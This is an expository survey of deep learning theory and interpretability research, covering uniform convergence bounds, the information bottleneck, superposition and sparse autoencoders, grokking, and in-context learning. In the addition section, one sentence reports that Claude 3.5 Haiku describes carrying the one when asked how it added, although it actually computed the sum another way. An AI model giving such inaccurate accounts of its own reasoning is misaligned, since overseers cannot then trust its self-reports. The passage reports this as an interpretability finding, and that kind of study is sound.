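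The reversed set, S′, is just as likely to occur as S, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound has to cover the case in which S′ is the training set and h is the classifier learned from S. In that case, h has test error nearly 0 but error 1 on S′. The definition allows us to ignore a share δ of training sets, but they must be the same ones for every function. Training sets come in such pairs, and the classifier learned from either set misclassifies every example in the other, so we would have to ignore about half of them. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for δ up to 1/4, no uniform bound can be smaller than 1 − ε, even if H contains only classifiers that training produces, all with test error below ε.

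They found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all the moved points wrong. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions would hardly affect test error but would make uniform bounds useless.

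Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed test error, and that it leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation. The result is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution. This is compatible with the theorem because learnability is defined over all distributions, so the quantifiers again differ in order and scope.

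### Bounding a stand-in instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but argue that the method still has a use. They introduce a stand-in Q, which behaves much like the learned classifier h but depends less on the details of the training set. On average over training sets, the gap we want to bound splits into three:

$$\text{test}(h)-\text{train}(h)=\bigl[\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(Q)\bigr]+\bigl[\text{test}(Q)-\text{train}(Q)\bigr]+\bigl[\text{train}(Q)-\text{train}(h)\bigr]$$

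Uniform convergence only has to handle the middle bracket, and other arguments deal with how far Q differs from h.

One of their examples uses strings of 40 bits, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are ones, and a training set of 1,000 strings. The classifier mislabels the exact opposite of each training string (all 40 bits flipped), unless that opposite is also in the training set, and labels every other string correctly. Its test error is below one in a billion, yet any uniform bound for the class is almost 1, because the set of opposites could equally well have been the training set.

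Negrea and colleagues construct Q by discarding the first k bits of every training string and redrawing them at random whenever Q classifies something. Q then gets a given opposite wrong only when the redrawn bits happen to match, which has a probability of about 1 in 2ᵏ. With k = 20, their formula bounds the original classifier's expected test error at about 0.7%, far above the true value but far below 100%.

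This shows that uniform convergence can still serve as one step in a proof. It doesn't show that the step is available for the networks people care about, because someone has to find a suitable stand-in, and in these examples the exact source of the failure was already known. The paper's other example, linear regression with more weights than data points, uses a stand-in trained on labels without noise. After a reader found an error, the proof was revised to use a stricter condition from earlier work by other researchers, and it now gives essentially the same bound as that work by a new method.

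### Do networks learn by forgetting?

The *information bottleneck* account of deep learning began with a small experiment and a very general conclusion. It measures how much a layer T reveals about the input X by their *mutual information*,

$$I(X;T)=H(X)-H(X\mid T)$$

which is the uncertainty about X, in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know T. A good layer, on this account, keeps the information needed to predict the label and discards the rest.

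Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained networks on the 4,096 possible inputs of 12 binary digits, so a layer could carry at most 12 bits about the input. The networks had tanh units, in layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. To estimate how much information each layer carried, the researchers sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. They repeated the training from 50 random starts. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed.

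Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second stage *compression*. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. They found the same two stages on another small task with a different network. On MNIST they checked only that the gradients became noisy in the expected way, and did not measure the information. They wrote that the finding "should be verified on larger problems", but that they were convinced it was general.

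In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested the theory's three main claims: that training has two stages, that compression causes good generalisation, and that random training steps cause compression. They concluded that none of them holds in general. Compression appeared with functions like tanh, which flatten out at both ends, but not with the more common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also appeared with full-batch gradient descent, so random batches weren't the cause.

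Tanh matters because of the bins. The top bin covers outputs from 0.933 to 1, which tanh produces from any input above 1.68. Suppose a unit receives 0.9 for one example and 1.2 for another. The outputs, 0.72 and 0.83, fall into different bins. If the weights then double, the unit receives 1.8 and 2.4, and both outputs fall into the top bin. The measured information falls, although a later layer could still tell the two outputs apart.

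The 2020 review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* explains that in a network without randomness, the true mutual information is vacuous and the usual estimates don't capture it. In the small experiment, a layer that gives each of the 4,096 inputs a different output carries all 12 bits, however close together the outputs are. The recorded decline may reflect outputs crowding together relative to the bins, which is a real change in the network but not a loss of information in the strict sense.

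Later measurements supported parts of the account. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) adapted the estimates to the network's outputs and found compression even with activation functions that don't flatten out. But the amount varied greatly between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided estimation by studying networks with such low numerical precision that the information could be calculated exactly. Both stages occurred in the output layer, but larger networks with many units per layer lost no information.

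*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a different measure, which shows compression in several cases where the standard one doesn't, including networks that learn simple mathematical functions. The new measure may prove useful, but if a measure is chosen because it shows compression, that compression is weak evidence for the theory. Whether compression explains generalisation is a separate question.

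### Which beliefs survived

Saxe and colleagues refuted the general belief that deep networks typically fit first, compress later, and generalise because they compress. Their counterexamples were the kind of ordinary networks the belief was about. They only had to switch to an activation function that practitioners already preferred, not find a contrived dataset. A narrower idea survived, because they also found that hidden layers do discard information irrelevant to the task. But the layers do this while fitting the data, and their total information about the input may keep rising.

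Researchers can no longer assume that uniform convergence will always give a useful bound if the class of functions is small enough, because Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample used the smallest class possible and the bound still failed. They can still apply the method to a stand-in for the learned function. How often that will help with real networks is an open question, and the counterexample doesn't show this because it was designed around symmetric noise.

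The counterexample refuted Adam's published convergence theorem, but it didn't challenge practitioners' confidence that they could tune Adam to train their networks, because a loss function designed to defeat particular settings can't refute a claim about typical problems. It can still reveal a weakness worth watching for, and Reddi and colleagues noted that their example helps explain why a large β₂ is advisable. That advice matters most with small batches, where large, informative gradients are more likely to be rare.

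## Do mechanisms found in tiny networks also appear in large ones?

A single toy network can be enough for a counterexample, but most people who find a mechanism in one hope that large networks use it too. Many of them work in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain what a network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Two of the field's best-known toy results concern how networks store features and how they add numbers, and researchers have since looked for both mechanisms in language models.

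### Two features in one dimension

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a photograph contains a dog's snout. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated features, which makes networks harder to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

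One proposed explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to find out whether this can happen at all. It squeezes n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights the squared error on each feature by its importance I:

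$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is simply on (1) or off (0), each is on with probability p independently of the other, and there is no bias b. If the network stores the first feature and ignores the second, it makes an error of 1 whenever the second is on, which costs p on average. It can also store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1:

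| Features on | Probability | Stored number | Rebuilt features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Errors occur only when both features are on, so sharing gives an average error of 2p². Dropping a feature gives an average error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with a dropped feature. Without the ReLU, the network would output −1 for the second feature whenever only the first was on, and sharing would give an average error of 2p, which is always worse than dropping a feature.

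A third option is to store both features in the same direction at reduced strength, so that the network outputs half of each when only one is on. The expected loss is then p(1 − p), which is the lowest of the three once p exceeds one third. Opposite directions are therefore best only for fairly rare features. The best option also depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the second feature count a quarter as much as errors on the first, opposite directions beat dropping the second feature only when p is below one fifth.

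Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a two-feature problem like this one while varying sparsity and importance. The networks ignored the extra feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or made both features share the dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which Elhage and colleagues compare to phase changes in physics, and roughly matched the results of a calculation of this kind.

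They then tried 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A model without the ReLU always stored the five most important features. The model with the ReLU did the same when features were always active, but stored more as features became sparser. The least important features were the first to share dimensions, initially as pairs pointing in opposite directions. With greater sparsity, other shapes appeared, including triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

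The pentagon shows how a network can remove interference. Five features can be represented as arrows in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. Turning one feature on also produces values of 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s. The bias also lowers the active feature's value, but lengthening all five arrows by about 20% corrects this. If only one on/off feature is active at a time, the network then reconstructs all five perfectly from two numbers.

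Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, and suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger, sparser ones. But they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". At that point, superposition was an account of how polysemantic neurons could arise, without evidence that they arose that way in real networks.

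### Unpacking a language model

If language models store features this way, somebody should be able to unpack them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to do this, roughly by running the toy model's squeeze backwards. It takes the numbers h from one layer of a language model, expands them into a much longer list f, and rebuilds h from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{e}h+b_{e}),\qquad \hat h=W_{d}f+b_{d},\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

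The penalty λ keeps most entries of f at zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each entry will represent a single feature.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into about 4,000 such features, most of them far easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024 they did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge, so the feature affected the model's behaviour. One critic of deep learning theory thinks toy models of superposition have been more productive than all the formal theory, because a leading lab uses methods derived from them.

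An early warning sign appeared in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), which pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model perform about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq added that reporting loss on a linear scale in papers obscured this. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls.

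Two results in 2025 were more discouraging. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. The team also gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and got scores on the usual quality measures similar to those for trained transformers. Perhaps text has a sparse structure that even random weights preserve.

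Neither result refutes superposition, because a poor unpacking method can fail even when there is something to unpack. But the second result considerably weakens the evidence for it. If readable features also turn up in an untrained network, finding them in a trained one doesn't show that training produced them. Interventions like the one with the bridge are better evidence, since they show that the model uses the direction in question.

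### Superposition and scaling laws

Separate evidence, which doesn't rely on sparse autoencoders, concerns *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. In 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used a version of the toy model to ask why loss falls regularly as models grow.

Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If a network stores nearly all its features in overlapping directions, which is called strong superposition, doubling its width should therefore halve the interference between them. In a toy model, the loss under strong superposition fell roughly as 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequencies. When superposition was weak, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. In several families of open language models, the directions that store word fragments had an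 average squared overlap of about 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on width also fell roughly as 1/m.

This is stronger evidence than finding readable features, because the toy model predicted a specific exponent that could have been wrong. But it doesn't show that interference causes the loss. Wider models usually have more layers too, and nobody varied the amount of superposition in the language models while holding everything else fixed.

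### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so every neuron has two.)

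The most direct challenge to the toy model came from varying the size of the improved image network 300-fold. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The toy model suggests that smaller networks would instead pack more unrelated features together. The basic toy model couldn't have shown Cammarata's result because its features are independent of one another and it has to rebuild each one separately, so there is no broader concept it could use in their place.

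Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, because it fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but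 usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised "expert" parts of a Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number needed for each word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so a description that is sparse in percentage terms can still be far too long to read.

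Reactions were divided. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what goes on inside the best models is still not understood. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

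Counting the poles separately also misses the simplest form of superposition. In the two-feature example, one dimension stores one feature as a positive number and an unrelated feature as a negative one. Each pole represents only one feature, so this dimension would be counted as clean. The 90% figure is therefore evidence against unrelated features sharing a sign, but not against opposite pairs.

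It also matters which part of a transformer the toy model resembles. Its squeezed layer h has no nonlinear function of its own. In that respect it resembles a layer of neurons less than it does the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 word fragments and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the fragments' directions have to overlap even if each neuron represents only one feature. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

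The recent findings thus mainly affect the claim that superposition explains polysemantic neurons and the suggestion that neurons compute in superposition. Both now look weaker than they did in 2022. The results about storage are mostly unaffected, and the scaling-law evidence concerns storage.

Researchers are also testing more directly how networks store features. If features overlap in the residual stream, large weights should connect some unrelated features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a trained one-layer transformer, scoring each weight by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. This model is a sensible step between toy networks and large ones because it has learned from language but is still small enough to analyze in detail.

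The assumption that features are directions is less secure. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers common language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one applies it. Adding two directions that each steer towards one task can steer the model towards an unrelated third task. In the toy model, a stronger push along a direction means more of the same feature. Hewitt searched for directions that steer the model in this way, so they may differ from those that arise in ordinary use, but they show that a model's response to a direction can be far from linear.

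### Adding on a clock face

The second mechanism concerns a task with a known right answer. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some of the entries missing. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on the missing entries. After many more passes through the same data, they began to get those right too. The researchers called this *grokking*.

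Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. In modular addition, one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by the modulus, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. With w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k a whole number that sets the frequency, it uses the school identities

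$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

A clock has modulus 12, and with k = 1 each hour is 30 degrees. In the sum 9 + 5, the 9 is at 270 degrees (cosine 0, sine −1) and the 5 is at 150 degrees (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The angle-addition identities give cos = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and sin = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Angles a full turn apart have the same sine and cosine, so this gives the remainder without dividing by 12.

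The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is right. On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, and the wrong answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87. Adding a second circle with k = 5, where each hour is 150 degrees, widens the gap. The right answer now scores 2 in total and the best wrong answer scores 1. With modulus 113, a single circle would separate the right answer from the nearest wrong one by only about 0.0015. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

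They tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting one key frequency badly damaged performance, while deleting all the non-key frequencies slightly improved it. They repeated such deletions at earlier stages of training to get two *progress measures*, the loss with only the key frequencies kept and the loss with only the key frequencies removed. Both changed steadily well before the network began to get new examples right. The network first memorised, then built the circular algorithm alongside the memorised answers, and finally discarded the memorised part, whose noise had been masking the algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. By these measures, the transition happens gradually inside the network, even though the test score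 rises suddenly.

The network switches from memorisation to the circular algorithm because training includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, and the circular algorithm can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues drew two new predictions from this explanation in 2023 and confirmed both. A network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples, because memorising a few answers requires only small weights. With an intermediate amount of data, the two solutions should need weights of about the same size to be equally confident, and the network should generalise only partly. The review also cites work that induced or removed grokking by changing the size of the starting weights, and that found it in tasks other than arithmetic.

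### A second way to go round the circle

Nanda and colleagues examined their networks unusually thoroughly, but other networks solve the same task differently. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers learn modular addition by one of two algorithms, which they called the Clock (the method described above) and the Pizza.

The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1, opposite 7. Both pairs sum to 2 on the clock, and every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, much like identifying which slice of a pizza a point is in.

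This method works poorly on a circle where the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a clock, for example, 10 and 4 also sum to 2, but their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line and so doesn't indicate the sum. A Pizza network therefore has to rely on circles with other frequencies for such pairs, while a Clock network doesn't have this problem. Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm towards the other by changing how much the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, could depend on the input.

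Both methods arrange numbers in circles, so finding that arrangement isn't enough to identify the algorithm, even though it is the easiest part to see.

### How language models add

The toy algorithm for modular addition might well fail to transfer to language models, because ordinary addition has no modulus and these models process numbers written in decimal. Even small transformers trained on longer sums use a different method. *Clustering and Alignment* cites work by Quirke and Barez in which such networks split the sum into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different algorithms for different positions.

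In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how three language models with six to eight billion weights add numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, a coil that circles while moving steadily in one direction. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the steady movement tracks the number's size. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' internal values with ones calculated from a fitted helix, the models kept much of their ability to add. They concluded that the models use a version of the Clock.

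The mechanism in language models resembles the toy network's, but its frequencies are different. The toy network's frequencies were arbitrary and varied from one training run to another, whereas those in language models match the way people write numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say they don't know exactly how the models get from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b, which is the step where the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ.

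Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, also from 2025, gave a different description of addition in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92, and another computes that its last digit is 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. The second pathway looks like a lookup table, with features for particular pairs of final digits. Some of these features also help the model compute the year of a journal issue from its volume number. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation is instead the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers traced these pathways in a substitute model made of learned features related to those of sparse autoencoders, then checked them by suppressing features in the original model.

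In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues gave a third, less tidy account. They attributed a Llama model's arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A circular representation with period 10 encodes a number's last digit, which could then be the input to a lookup table. Adding last digits is addition modulo 10, but there are only 55 pairs of digits to memorise, ignoring order, compared with 6,441 pairs of numbers in the toy task. If efficiency determines whether a network memorises or calculates, as Varma and colleagues argue, training may put little pressure on a language model to calculate the last digit of a sum, even if the model stores digits on a circle.

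### When do two networks share a mechanism?

Whether language models "add like the toy network" thus depends on how detailed the description is. Both have periodic features, but their frequencies differ, and they may or may not share the trigonometric step.

The same difficulty arises when comparing toy networks with each other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the clock algorithm to *groups*, which are sets of operations that one can combine, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The extended algorithm uses matrices in place of rotations. They concluded that small networks all use this family of algorithms, but that the particular matrices and the order in which a network learns them vary from run to run. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied similar networks and found a different algorithm, which divides the shuffles into equal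 blocks. They argued that much of the earlier evidence would have looked the same whichever algorithm the networks used.

In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier explanations had missed. They tested their own explanation more strictly, by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without checking every possible input. For the five-card task, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. To pass this test, an explanation has to account for nearly everything that matters to the output, whereas it can pass a few ablation tests without doing so.

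Another way to settle such disputes is to describe the algorithms more abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and the network combines this information. This may well be right, and results may transfer best at this level of description. But a more abstract description rules out less. Knowing that a network uses periodic features rules out the school method of carrying digits, but it isn't enough to predict which sums will be hard for the network.

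A claim that two networks share a mechanism is therefore most useful when it predicts something untested about the second network. The Pizza algorithm's weakness suggests one such test. On a circle that repeats every 10, the digits 2 and 7 are exactly opposite, so a midpoint method would get no direction from them, while a rotation method would handle them as easily as 2 and 3. Researchers could isolate that circle in a language model, give the model opposite and non-opposite pairs, and check whether it still gets the last digit of the sum right.

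## What have theorems paired with small experiments shown about language models?

Theorems about toy models can supply predictions about language models, because each theorem depends on conditions that researchers can remove. If removing a condition changes the predicted effect in a small experiment, researchers can check whether the same condition matters in a pretrained language model. Researchers have a proof, a small experiment and tests on language models for at least three effects: learning from examples in a prompt, failing to reverse a learned fact, and passing on a trait through unrelated data.

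### Gradient descent inside a prompt

If a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, a language model can often translate the next word in the same format, although its weights don't change. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) suggested that this works because a transformer's layers carry out gradient descent on the examples while they process the prompt.

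Their toy task is linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples of inputs x with outputs y, related by a hidden linear rule that changes from prompt to prompt, followed by a new x. An attention layer scores how well the new position matches each earlier one, multiplies a value from each earlier position by its score, and adds up the results. Standard attention first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left out this step, which makes the attention *linear*. They then chose weights so that the score compares the two inputs and the value is proportional to the example's output. In the simplest version, the layer predicts

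$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

An ordinary linear model gives the same prediction if it starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on the N examples at learning rate η. The step sets the weights to η times the average of yᵢxᵢ, and multiplying them by the new x gives the formula above.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the rule is y = 2x, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). The average of yᵢxᵢ is 5, so a learning rate of 0.4 gives the correct slope of 2. But if the examples are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the average is 2, and the same rate gives a slope of 0.8. An exact solution would divide by the average squared input, but linear attention can't do that in one layer. A single step at a fixed learning rate is accurate only when the inputs have roughly the spread the rate was chosen for.

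The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers. On 10,000 further problems, its loss matched that of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, a layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones also had the same loss. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, both methods got worse in the same way. This last result is especially good evidence that the trained layer performs a gradient step, because few of the algorithms that solve familiar problems would also make the same errors on unfamiliar ones.

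Later theorems explain the match. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that no single linear attention layer can do better than one gradient step on this kind of task if the inputs are normally distributed and vary equally in every direction. They showed that the layer's loss is a constant plus the average squared difference between its predictions and those of ridge regression, the best method for noisy data of this kind. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix, which the layer can't do, and one gradient step is the closest it can get. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training with infinitely small steps reaches this optimum from a suitable random start.

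The result depends on both the data and the layer's limits. If inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer rescales its gradient step to compensate. Even if the outputs come from a nonlinear function, the best layer still takes a gradient step for linear regression, because it can't represent anything more complicated.

Deeper networks match gradient descent less closely. Transformers with two or five linear attention layers did better than the same number of gradient descent steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a modified method that also corrects for curvature, and for five layers they had to tune ten numbers, which makes the good fit less informative. More recently, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reported that trained transformers with linear attention mainly learn to calculate the exact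 solution, not the steps of gradient descent. The gradient descent description is therefore disputed even for toy transformers, except in the single-layer case that the theorems cover.

### Do pretrained models work this way?

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn from prompts by similar mechanisms, though they expected their results to explain only part of the process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that people were making two different claims. One is that, for any given task, there exist transformer weights that carry out gradient descent. The other is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so for every task. The claims differ in the order of "for every" and "there exists", which also matters in the theorems about Adam, and the construction supports only the first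 claim.

The small transformers also trained only on regression prompts, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The constructed weights look unlike real ones. At the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would be zero, while the model's actual matrices are much less sparse.

Shen and colleagues then tested LLaMa-7B itself. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result, and it doesn't affect the formula above either. But order strongly affects the output of language models. With eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, the prompted model's output probabilities varied more than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning used optimisers such as Adam. The ten most likely next word fragments also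 overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took hundreds of examples to get results comparable to prompting with a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the task from the examples and then use what it has already learned about that task.

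This is strong evidence that prompting isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the language model. It is weaker evidence against the original proposal, in which a small linear model learns, represented only in the numbers passing through the layers. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the network that might act as the small model.

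An earlier study had reported that prompting and fine-tuning push a model's attention outputs in similar directions. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and added transformers with random weights, which can't learn from prompts, as a control. On four of five datasets, the untrained models scored at least as high as the trained one (on one of them, 0.09 against 0.05, where 1 means identical directions). The first measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that learns from its prompt from one that doesn't, though the control doesn't eliminate every similarity, because the trained model did better on some datasets by a second measure.

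A more general theorem has the same weakness. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is exactly the same as that of a change in its weights. Let a be the attention layer's output without the examples, δ what the examples add to it, and W the weights that come next. Then we can remove the examples and add

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

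to W instead. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, which is exactly the missing contribution. Dherin and colleagues also show that, as the prompt gets longer, the successive changes can take the form of gradient steps. But they note that any sequence of additions can take this form, given a suitable choice of loss. The theorem covers every prompt and every set of weights, including random ones, so it can't show that training taught a model to learn by gradient descent. (With linear attention and the right weights, they do recover a gradient step on a regression loss.)

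Removing parts of real models has so far been more informative. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of *attention head*, the units that perform attention in parallel within a layer. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Researchers first found them in very small transformers, and many considered them the main mechanism of in-context learning. *Function-vector heads* carry a compact code for the task, and adding this code to a model's internal numbers can make the model perform the task without examples.

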